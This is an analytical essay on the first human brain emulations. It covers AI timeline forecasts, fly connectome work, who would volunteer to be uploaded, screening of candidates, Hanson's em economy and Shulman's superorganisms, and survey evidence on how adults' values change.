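Most AI forecasts are earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects much slower progress. Its median member gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.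 If that happens, the median date is 2050 and the chance of it happening by 2065 is 75%, so the overall chance by 2065 is roughly 60%. Enhanced people would then have perhaps a 40% chance of arriving before AI this capable on the slow forecast, and almost none on the fast one unless governments stop AI development, which kh wants them to do.

AI might speed up the laboratory work, but it can't do much to shorten childhood. Even if it perfected artificial wombs and the rest of the technology by 2030, children born in 2031 wouldn't turn 20 until 2051. Millidge counts this delay as the one point in favour of enhancement, because people would have 10 to 20 years after the first births to see how the children were turning out. In that time they could move the children into families or stop creating more.

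## Who would be the first people uploaded

Each emulation would start with an adult's abilities and convictions, so an uploading project wouldn't have to wait for anyone to grow up. The project's choice of which adults to scan would therefore matter from the first day.

Nobody has uploaded a human, and the most advanced work so far is on fruit flies. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of both male and female adult fly brains. The male map, released in September 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026) and is the largest brain map to date (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*). In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of a female fly's 139,255 neurons driving a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. This fly can't form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).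 In another digital fly, researchers connected each of 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons. When they prompted it to turn, the neurons that adjust its gait fired much as they do in a living fly (许, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 2026). In late 2025, people were still correcting the first maps of whole zebrafish larva brains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. One estimate puts a mouse map another 10 to 15 years away (McGovern Institute, *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*).

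A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what makes a brain work, including the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron, so modellers have to guess or tune these. Mineault (2026) responded to a craze for videos of virtual flies playing computer games by writing, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, that "we have not uploaded flies". Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a good emulation. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes connecting the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and training an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very realistically but was biologically meaningless. The first human upload might likewise talk like the volunteer without having the volunteer's values.

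### Why early volunteers might be unusual

Mapping a brain's individual connections currently destroys the brain. Alex Mennen argues in a LessWrong post that the first methods of uploading people will probably be destructive too, and may be very risky, so the people who agree to them may be unusually willing to take risks.

Mennen describes a second filter, which would apply after uploading. An emulation that wanted to become more intelligent could make many copies of itself with random changes, keep the best and repeat. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so this would create many psychologically broken copies, and only an emulation that wasn't horrified by this would go ahead. Mennen thinks both filters select against people who are cautious and want to keep their values stable.

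Some people may volunteer because they think the odds are better than other people do, not because they are especially brave. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* gives some evidence of this from cryonics, the storage of a body or head at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving the person later. Respondents who had signed up for cryonics, or were considering it, gave it a higher probability of working than other respondents did. If uploading attracts people in the same way, the first volunteers will tend to be technological optimists, including some who have badly misjudged the risk.

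LessWrong users suggested other candidates when someone there asked whom a for-profit company would emulate first. One reply suggested people dying of something that doesn't affect the brain, since they would have little to lose. Once the method worked, very rich people with terminal illnesses would follow. Where euthanasia is legal, some patients might choose not to wait for a natural death, and eventually a healthy rich person might arrange to die. Another reply listed the highest bidder, enthusiasts from LessWrong, and someone chosen for publicity, such as a photogenic sick child or a scientist like Stephen Hawking. It also listed the ideal worker, who would be punctual, loyal and untroubled by being switched off.

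Researchers might also upload themselves first. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in Kennedy's own healthy brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. If the first uploads came from that group, the founders would be a few members of a very small profession.

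Of all these groups, the terminally ill would probably have the broadest range of values, since fatal diseases affect people of every religion and party. Doctors diagnose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the disease Hawking had, in roughly 5,000 Americans a year. If 1% of them volunteered, a project would have 50 candidates a year from one disease in one country. But the values of patients who want to be uploaded might differ from those of patients who don't.

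### Who signs up to be preserved

The members of cryonics organisations are the closest thing to a waiting list for uploading. Alcor, in Arizona, had 1,397 members at the end of 2021, along with 189 "patients", its term for people already in storage. A year earlier, about three-quarters of its patients were male (134 male and 47 female).

The Cryonics Institute, in Michigan, has published an undated list of its members by country. Of roughly 1,650 members, 1,134 lived in the United States, 111 in the United Kingdom, 100 in Canada, 65 in Australia and 63 in Germany. China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people, had four members in total. The formula for the effective number of founders, applied to countries instead of people, gives about two for this list and about 14 for the world's population.

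These counts don't cover education or politics, and surveys of cryonicists are rare. One of the most detailed had 244 respondents, according to the Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists*, but they came largely from online cryonics communities. People who join these communities are probably more enthusiastic about cryonics than those who sign up for it and then give it little thought.

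Enthusiasm also seems to vary within the United States. The McGovern Institute quotes a TEDxMIT talk by Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulating a worm. Deng said that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" at the mention of whole brain emulation, while people in Boston tend to look suspicious. Boston has many neuroscientists, so this difference probably has more to do with local culture than with knowledge of the brain.

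Cryonics members are an imperfect guide to who would volunteer for uploading. They have agreed to a procedure performed after death, which takes money and a willingness to put up with relatives' disapproval, but not much courage. Some hope to get their old bodies back and might refuse to become software. The figures on current members will also be out of date by the time people can volunteer. If a map of the mouse brain takes until the late 2030s, the first human volunteers may be in primary school now.

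### Who approves of uploading

Surveys of the general public give a better idea of who finds uploading acceptable. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. In the pilot, 268 Americans read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that his actions should be illegal. In the first main study, 160 visitors to a library in Espoo read Finnish versions of the story.

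The table shows how much approval, rated on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point on scales of participants' interests and moral concerns. Purity here means moral concern with decency, chastity and degradation.

| Participant's characteristic | Effect on approval, United States | Effect on approval, Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in science fiction | +0.10 | +0.24 |
| Religiosity | −0.11 | No clear effect |
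| Concern for purity | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Respect for authority | No clear effect | −0.26 |
| Concern about harm | No clear effect | −0.23 |
| Education | No clear effect | No clear effect |

All else being equal, a Finn at the top of the science-fiction scale would approve of uploading about 1.4 points more than one at the bottom. For Americans, the difference would be 0.6 points. These characteristics together explained about a fifth of the differences in approval in the American sample and nearly a third in the Finnish one. Approval was the same whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

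The results for purity and authority matter most for the range of values carried forward, because purity and authority are themselves values. Volunteers drawn from people who approve of uploading would include too few people with strong feelings about purity, even if every volunteer were kind and honest. In the United States, they would also include too few religious people.

Laakasuo and colleagues also found that people who were anxious about death, and people who condemned suicide, were more accepting of uploading. This doesn't fit well with Mennen's picture of daring volunteers, since some of the first people to volunteer may do so because they are afraid of death.

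*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, 2021), a later study of 1,007 English-speaking adults, found that those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate other people for one's own ends, looked more favourably on mind uploading. Utilitarian moral attitudes, which judge actions by their overall consequences, accounted for part of the link. Psychopathy was linked to approval only through Machiavellianism, according to Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance but expected psychopathy to be the trait that mattered, so the result for Machiavellianism deserves a little less confidence than if they had predicted it.

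The earlier Finnish study gives another reason for caution, because none of the six broad personality traits it measured predicted approval. One of those traits was honesty-humility, which is roughly a lack of interest in manipulating others for gain. But a study with only 160 participants would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time, so the two findings are compatible if the link between manipulativeness and approval is real but weak.

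Neither study shows who would volunteer. In the story, the procedure works and the scientist wakes up, but a real volunteer would have to consider the possibility of dying and being replaced by a poor imitation, or by nothing. Someone can think the fictional scientist did nothing wrong and still refuse to let anyone slice up their own brain. The 2021 study measured approval, so its conclusion that antisocial people could disproportionately adopt the technology goes further than its evidence.

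PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* describes research in which participants read about several kinds of enhancement, including drugs, brain stimulation, genetic enhancement and mind uploading, and said how likely they would be to use each one if it existed. People with higher scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy were more willing to enhance themselves. This could bias who chooses uploading, and also who chooses genetic enhancement. However, participants' answers did not commit them to anything, and people are poor at predicting what they would do when faced with the real choice.

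### How self-selection could magnify a weak link

A weak link between manipulativeness and willingness could still matter if very few people volunteered. The calculation is the same as for polygenic scores. If volunteers are on average k standard deviations more willing than the public, and willingness correlates with Machiavellianism at r, then

average Machiavellianism of volunteers = k × r

in standard deviations above the mean. When one person in 10,000 volunteers, k is about 4. With a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess, the average volunteer would be 0.8 standard deviations more Machiavellian than the public.

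The next table shows what share of volunteers would be highly Machiavellian, meaning more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the general population the share is 2.3%.

| Share of people who volunteer | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| 1 in a million | 7% | 15% | 29% |

The lower rows are realistic. Cryonics doesn't require anyone to die early, yet even if every Alcor member were American, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute together would have signed up only about one American adult in 100,000.

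Most volunteers would be unobjectionable even in the worst case in the table. But if 11% of volunteers were highly Machiavellian, a project that started with five of them would have a 44% chance of including at least one highly Machiavellian person, compared with an 11% chance for five people picked at random.

The calculation assumes that the correlation stays equally strong among the people keenest to be uploaded, which nobody has tested. The same calculation applies to harmless traits. An interest in science fiction probably correlates with willingness at least as strongly as Machiavellianism does, so a small group of first volunteers could consist almost entirely of science-fiction fans.

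### Preserved brains and safety-minded enthusiasts

A commenter on Mennen's post suggested starting with brains already in storage. This would avoid killing anyone, remove the need for daring volunteers, and avoid some of the legal trouble of slicing up a living person's brain.

Stored brains have a serious technical disadvantage, though. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that emulation relies on recordings from the living brain because nobody can yet reliably infer how neurons behave from structure alone. Nobody made such recordings of the patients at Alcor, so emulating them would require a much better understanding of how structure determines function than emulating a volunteer who had spent months with implanted electrodes.

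Uploading Alcor's patients first would also replace one self-selected group with another. They are mostly men who could pay for preservation and believed it might work, decades before most people had heard of the idea. They can't be interviewed or withdraw their consent. Those who died in the 1980s presumably also hold some opinions that their grandchildren would find objectionable.

The commenter also suggested that people worried about dangerous AI sign up for preservation and ask to be revived early, accepting a higher risk of permanent loss, so that the first successful uploads would be cautious people. To increase their numbers, the commenter proposed handing out copies of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, at cryonics conventions. The plan might work, but it would deliberately select the first uploads from people persuaded by the same book.

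Mennen's own reason for optimism is that people enthusiastic about uploading already tend to be concerned about AI safety. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It reports on a meeting in Berkeley of about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders who wanted to use emulation and other neurotechnology to make AI safer. The guests included Benson-Tilsen and people from OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and Eon Systems. But a workshop on emulation for safe AI was bound to attract people interested in both.

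Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI safety tend to like the idea of uploading, but most people who like the idea may never have thought about AI safety. If 600 of 1,000 safety researchers were keen on uploading, and 100,000 people worldwide were equally keen, fewer than 1% of the enthusiasts would be safety researchers. Mennen agreed that the benefit would probably be small. Caring about safety is also different from having ordinary values. A group of careful, well-meaning people from Berkeley would be much safer than a group of reckless ones, but no more representative.

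A third commenter suggested using embryo selection to make the first uploads more intelligent, since the children would have time to grow up before uploading worked. The candidates would then be selected twice, first by whether their families could afford embryo selection and later by whether they were willing to be scanned.

### Screening the candidates

Mennen thinks uploading would be safer as a monopoly, or under heavy regulation, than if anyone could do it. A single organisation could turn away reckless or malicious candidates. It could also make its emulations modify themselves slowly, or stop, which would be hard to arrange among many competitors.

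Screening for bad character could help a lot, even with a mediocre test. Suppose 11% of applicants are highly Machiavellian, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of everyone else. Highly Machiavellian people would then make up 2.7% of those accepted, close to their share of the general population. But manipulative people are good at telling interviewers what they want to hear, so former colleagues, ex-spouses and court records would probably be more informative than a questionnaire.

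Choosing people for good character is harder to do neutrally than rejecting them for bad character. Nearly everyone would agree to exclude a convicted fraudster, but far fewer would agree on whether the ideal founder is a nun, a union organiser, a surgeon or a mother of six. If a project accepted one applicant in a thousand for outstanding virtue, the winners would mostly reflect the judges' idea of virtue. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want enhanced people to be visibly altruistic, but a strict Calvinist and a San Francisco philanthropist would look for different signs of altruism.

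The people who choose the candidates would also be self-selected. In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, the company scans "high-functioning" people who eagerly volunteered, so it has already applied a standard of its own. Employees who raise ethical concerns about the project tend to leave quietly. Any company might lose staff this way, and the people with the fewest doubts would be left to choose the candidates. A company that planned to sell copies would also be tempted to select people for being good workers and claim it had selected them for good character.

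Giving several groups a veto would stop any one of them from choosing only people like itself. Similarly, lawyers for both sides in a trial can reject jurors but can't pick them. But vetoes also narrow the range of people chosen. If five groups each independently rejected 30% of applicants, only 17% would get through, and they would tend to be people nobody found objectionable. They might be a safe choice, but few of them would hold the kind of stubborn minority moral views that have sometimes turned out to be right.

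The best way to choose the first people uploaded is probably to publish a short list of grounds for rejection, then hold a lottery among everyone who passes. The screeners would then have to defend a few exclusions instead of an entire theory of the good person. They would still have to decide which beliefs were disqualifying, and people would argue fiercely over applicants who wanted, say, to replace democracy with religious law.

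Screening can only select among people who apply, so a project that relied on volunteers would upload almost no one who finds the idea unappealing. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, doubts that a life as thoughts on a computer would be meaningful. She values her body and her connection to nature as much as her thoughts, and thinks people would do better to protect the Earth's ecosystems than to pursue digital immortality. Many people who have never heard of brain emulation would probably agree with her.

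## An economy run by copies of a few people

Screening and lotteries could settle whom a project scans, but not how many copies are made of each founder. If employers decided that, most of the population could be copies of a few founders, even if the original group was carefully balanced. The economist Robin Hanson expects roughly this in *The Age of Em* (2016). He forecasts an economy of billions or perhaps trillions of emulations ("ems"), with copies of about a thousand people earning most of the wages.

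### From one scan to a thousand workers

The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) in which Google wants a thousand programmers, so it finds one who is very clever and hard-working and copies her a thousand times. Each copy remembers the programmer's whole life, including her agreement to take the job, and then has experiences of her own.

Copying also drives down pay. As long as an emulated programmer earns more than it costs to rent the computer she runs on, somebody can profit by making another copy. The copies compete, and the wage falls until it roughly covers hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson thinks that scans of 1,000 people, plus 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, would bring almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation. At these wages, emulations wouldn't go hungry and could live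 in beautiful virtual houses, but they would have to work most of the time.

When pay barely covers costs, small differences in productivity decide who gets the work. *Boost For Being Best*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, estimates these differences. Among 10 billion people, the best at a given task should be about 6.4 standard deviations above average but only about 0.15 above the second best. Given the spread of wages today, the best would be slightly over 3% more productive than the second best. In a 70-hour week, the best clan could use that advantage to take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day, or perhaps an hour on more generous assumptions.

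An unprofitable conviction can easily be a bigger disadvantage than that. Emulations who kept the Sabbath would lose one working day in seven, so they would have to be about 17% more productive on the other six to match rivals who worked every day.

Large clans can also spread the cost of training one member over many copies, and customers know what to expect from them. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as John. That is about one founder for every eight million people alive today. The figure of 1,000 is a guess. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected most emulations to come from a few hundred clans, partly by analogy with the few brands that dominate most kinds of food and sporting goods. He also put the number of founders at "a few hundred" in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan.

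The forecast depends on emulations arriving before AI that could do the same jobs, and Hanson's reasons for expecting this look weaker now. According to Alexander, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had moved toward human ability in 20 years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. But most of the AI forecasts described earlier are in years or decades, and the most advanced emulations so far are of flies. In an undated interview with Info-Tech, Hanson said he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future he imagined would arrive later than he had hoped.

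If AI did the work more cheaply, nobody would make thousands of copies of emulated programmers. So the forecast is more useful as an account of how competition would affect emulations' values if governments stopped AI development.

### How many founders would remain

A thousand clans of equal size would have an effective number of founders of 1,000. But a competition that picks out a thousand people from billions is unlikely to reward all thousand equally. If one clan made up half the population and the other 999 shared the rest equally, the number would be

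N_eff = 1 / (0.5² + 999 × (0.5 / 999)²) = 1 / 0.25025 ≈ 4

The 999 smaller clans add only 0.00025 to the sum, so the answer would still be about 4 if there were 9,999 of them.

Hanson thinks the largest clan would probably make up no more than a third of the population. If no clan's share is greater than s, the effective number of founders is at least 1/s, so a limit of one third guarantees only three. In the second row of the table, the second-largest clan is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of the size, and so on, which is roughly how the sizes of large cities and firms compare today.

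| How 1,000 clans divide the population | Largest clan's share | Effective number of founders |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| In inverse proportion to their rank | 13% | 34 |
| One has a third, the rest share equally | 33% | 9 |
| One has half, the rest share equally | 50% | 4 |

Counting copies can also understate how concentrated influence is, because emulations would run at different speeds. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run faster than other workers, and speeds to cluster into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below. Suppose one clan of managers makes up 10% of all copies and runs eight times as fast as the other 999 clans, which are equal in size. The effective number of founders is a little over 90 if every copy counts equally, but about 4.5 if copies are weighted by how much thinking they do, because the managers then account for 47% of the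 total.

### Which values employers would copy

Even if there were a thousand equal clans, they would all have won the same competition, so they would probably share some values. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Caspar Oesterheld lists what these values might be, drawing mostly on Hanson's book. Some items rest on evidence about people today, while others are closer to guesses.

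Hanson expects emulations to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours a day by their own clocks, since people who want less leisure are cheaper to employ. There is good evidence that people can work nearly this much. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to his colleague Bryan Caplan, he cites average working weeks of 68 to 75 hours for men in the United States, France and Germany between about 1820 and 1850. There is much less evidence about how such a life affects a person's other priorities. Hanson found little academic work on people who work around 80 hours a week or more, so he asked readers of Overcoming Bias for their stories.

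Low pay alone may not make people work longer. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) finds no evidence that working hours fall among people of prime working age as economies develop. But Hanson's forecast doesn't depend on poverty changing anyone's habits, because employers could copy people who already work long hours.

The willingness to make short-lived copies is harder to study, because no worker today has had to decide whether to make one. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur". An emulation would split off a spur to do a task lasting an hour or so, and the spur would then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so anyone who refused to make them would struggle to find work. He expects successful emulations to think of ending a spur as choosing not to remember something, rather than as dying.

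Philosophers are split on a similar question. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the person dies. Answers to a thought experiment may not predict what people would do as a spur with ten minutes left.

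Acceptance of short-lived copies could make up for a dislike of long hours. Alexander describes an emulation that spends each day on holiday and makes a thousand copies every morning, each of which works for 24 hours before the company deletes it. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays, yet only about 0.1% of the computing is used for leisure. A founder who loved holidays but didn't mind deletion would do better than a workaholic who refused to make short-lived copies. Even the Sabbath-keepers could compete if their employer always copied them just after a Sabbath. Competition would therefore probably favour acceptance of short-lived copies more than any other value on Oesterheld's list.

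Acceptance of short-lived copies could also spread very quickly. Suppose that 1% of the first emulations accept them, and that this group doubles every month while the number of other emulations stays the same. The group would be a majority within seven months and about 99% of the population after 13. Hanson assumes that the whole economy doubles every month, and Caplan, in a 2016 review on Econlib, calls this growth forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". But even if doubling took two years, the group would be a majority in 14 years. The traditional minority in the earlier model of parents passing on their values needed about 30 generations. The change among emulations would hardly count as a society revising its values, because nobody has to change their mind. Copies of people who don't object to deletion would outnumber the people who do.

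Hanson's prediction that emulations would have more traditional attitudes is weaker. He argues that poverty and social pressure made subsistence farmers value religion, patriotism, hierarchy and self-sacrifice, and that people have moved towards tolerance, self-expression and leisure as they have become richer. Since emulations would be poor, he expects them to become more like farmers again, except in their attitudes to sex. His main evidence is that poor countries today are more traditional than rich ones. Caplan objects that income barely correlates with conservatism, because the rich tend to be socially liberal but economically conservative. Hanson answers that he was writing about differences between nations and had explained what he meant by conservatism.

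That answers Caplan's objection but does little to support the prediction. Poor countries also have more disease and less schooling than rich ones, while emulations would have no physical illness and plenty of training. Emulations would also be copies of extremely able people, and Ahlskog's study of Swedish twins suggests that ability tends to make people less conservative on social questions.

The table gives some of the other items on Oesterheld's list.

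| Expected value or trait | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious, agreeable and seldom anxious | Productive people tend to have these traits | Evidence about workers today |
| Less support for war | Most emulations would have lived for 50 years or more | Evidence about age groups today |
| More concern for animals | Emulations wouldn't eat animals or test drugs on them | Guess from a psychological theory |
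| Less concern for nature | Emulations might not feel that they depended on it | Guess |
| Less concern about suffering | Emulations would seldom suffer themselves | Guess |

Some of these predictions conflict with the return to farmers' values, which would make emulations more comfortable with war and less bothered by violence towards animals. Oesterheld thinks the arguments should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most, partly because the list is meant to apply to other civilisations as well as ours. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson calls his own conclusions "educated and often weak guesses".

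### Docile workers or difficult ones

Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. If so, Hanson would be wrong to predict emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary people. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that copying would also help employers exploit their workers. They could give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, see how much they achieved, then threaten every other copy with horrible pain for achieving less.

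Alexander worries more about employers adjusting minds directly. They could simulate a stimulant drug without its side effects and raise the dose whenever a worker started thinking about philosophy. They might also control the part of the brain that produces pleasure. Alexander thinks it would then matter little that the workers had once been human.

Hanson replies that the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and he doubts that torture would make them more productive. Threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that workers who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. On this view, competition would preserve much of human nature because those traits are useful.

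Hanson is probably right about jobs that require judgement. He compares emulations to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, few of whom are known for humility. But usefulness protects only the human traits that raise output. Copies could keep their founder's curiosity and sense of humour, but copies who took a year off to care for a dying friend, or refused to work on weapons, would gradually lose their place to clans that did neither.

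### Shulman's superorganisms

Hanson's clans compete in a market, and their members mostly look after themselves. Shulman considers what would happen if clan members cared more about the clan's aims than about their own survival. He calls such a group a superorganism.

To create a superorganism, its organisers would save an emulation's state and run copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, while also inspecting the software directly. Once they found a state whose loyalties were clear, they could make as many copies as they needed. Normally the copies' values would drift apart as they had different experiences. Members of a superorganism would prevent this by agreeing to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state.

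Starting every guard's shift from the same saved state would prevent guards from building up grievances. The Ottoman sultans had no such protection against the janissaries, who had time to develop interests of their own. It would also be an extreme form of value lock-in, because the organisers would have removed every opportunity for the guards to reconsider.

Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms. They could save a worker's most productive state and use a fresh copy of it for every short task. They could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Wages would be close to the cost of running an emulation, so even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid other emulations for computers. A country that banned superorganisms might soon become far poorer and weaker than one that allowed them.

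War would add to the pressure. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the dead with copies, so its members would see the losses as no worse than everyday deletion.

The main danger is that a single set of values could override everyone else's. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one loyalist, enough to watch each resident individually. Shulman points out that such a force could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian one. Even if the rest of the population consisted of a thousand equal clans, the effective number of founders among the people with weapons would be one.

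The same reliability might help rival states keep agreements. Suppose two hostile governments, each run by its own superorganism, want to ban a dangerous technology. They could form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, each able to raise the alarm independently. The inspectors would send only short public messages and regularly return to their saved states, so neither government would have to fear leaks of its military secrets.

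Shulman thinks cooperation of this kind could stop a race in which emulations accept growing risks of insanity or altered values in return for higher output. Such a race might eventually leave a population that earlier people would have considered worthless. He recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations to make a good outcome more likely. But if those emulations founded a world government, the screeners' idea of good character could become permanent.

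### Hanson's response to Shulman

Hanson doubts that shared values would be so easy to achieve or so useful. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that animals and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind, which would make finding and removing every divergence difficult.

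He also thinks that relying on copies of a single saved state would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy learns to design bridges and another to negotiate contracts, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. The organisers would then have to use a copy that is fairly good at everything, and it would lose each job to a specialist.

Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way. Hanson writes that there is "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". He grants that copies of one highly trained worker could cooperate somewhat more easily, and that emulations' organisations might be somewhat larger than ours.

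This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over the economy, but it is less convincing about armies and police. A dictator would probably accept guards who learned nothing new if they never changed sides. Contracts also need enforcers, who might themselves be copies. Even in Hanson's version, emulations must accept that they will end when their money runs out, so competition would still favour people who don't much mind this.

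### How light the regulation would be

Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly to keep the analysis simple. Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson, which is a reason to doubt many of the predictions about values. The history of work gives this view some support. Gethin and Saez find that working hours depend on social choices about schooling, pensions, regulation and income support, so governments have been able to influence how much people work even in competitive economies.

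The simplest way to protect the range of founders would be to limit the size of each clan. If no clan could exceed 1% of the population, the effective number of founders would be at least 100, and a limit of 0.1% would guarantee at least 1,000. Hanson thinks regulating copying this strictly would require strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Shulman expects countries with strict rules to fall behind, and suggests that enforcing the rules might itself require police made up of superorganisms.

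Ordinary people would at least start in a strong position, because they would own almost everything. Hanson expects them to lose their wages but grow rich from their investments, and Caplan concludes that they would be "ultimately in charge". They could then keep influencing what emulations produced, even if they did little of the work.

Their property might not be safe for long, though. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the chance would be around 40% in a single calendar year. That implies about 100 generations a year. Hanson's typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, so with 30 subjective years to a generation, there would be about 33 generations a year and a 15% chance of seizure. Even at 15% a year, the chance over 30 calendar years would be more than 99%.

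The difference in speed would also make it hard to regulate emulations after they had taken over the economy. If a human parliament took a year to pass a law, a typical emulation would experience a thousand years in that time. Limits on copying would probably have to take effect before the first large clans formed.

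## Whether an uploaded person's values would stay the same

Employers and governments could change what a population of emulations believes just by choosing which ones to copy. A single emulation might also change its mind, though people often picture an upload as an adult whose opinions stay as they were on the day of the scan.

A stored brain scan is only a file, so the values recorded in it don't change. A running emulation that works as a brain does will form memories and learn from them, so it can be persuaded by an argument or lose interest in its religion. Its values would stay close to those in the scan only if it couldn't learn, like Eon's digital fly, or if someone kept resetting it, as in Shulman's superorganisms, whose members agree to be deleted before their values diverge.

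Suppose a project scans a woman in 2060. A copy first run in 2160 would start with the opinions she held in 2060, however much everyone else had changed, while a copy that had been running since 2060 would have had at least a century to reconsider them. Nobody has observed a mind for that long, but sociologists have followed living adults for years and sometimes decades. An accurate emulation should at first change about as much as those adults do.

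### How much living adults change

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for lasting change in people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, its interviewers followed three groups of people, questioning each group three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey analysed 183 items, mostly about attitudes but also about habits such as going to church.

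The method depends on the third interview. Someone who gives a new answer in the second interview may have changed their mind, or may have misread the question. If people change their minds for good, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they have a settled view and only wobble around it, the two earlier answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted the equation

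expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant, β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means that people only wobble, and a φ near 1 means that their changes last.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all of these changes had been temporary fluctuations, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That is probably an undercount. The total would also be 147 if 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, had changed for good and half of the other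 220 had repeated their new answer by chance.

Kiley and Vaisey counted 75 of the 183 items, about 40%, as showing no lasting change. On most items, fewer than 1% of people changed permanently, and no more than 5% did on any item. Even if these rates of change were doubled, adults would still seldom change their minds.

Lasting change was somewhat more common among people under 30, at least on some items. People over that age showed no evidence of lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. But older people changed more on a few questions, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because they had only recently had to think about them. All six items on gay rights, which politicians and the press were discussing constantly at the time, also showed lasting change. Emulations would have to think about many questions that nobody has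 faced, such as what they owe their own copies, and their opinions on those would probably be much less settled than their opinions on abortion.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method, treating each item in each group as a separate case. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases, a model of lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

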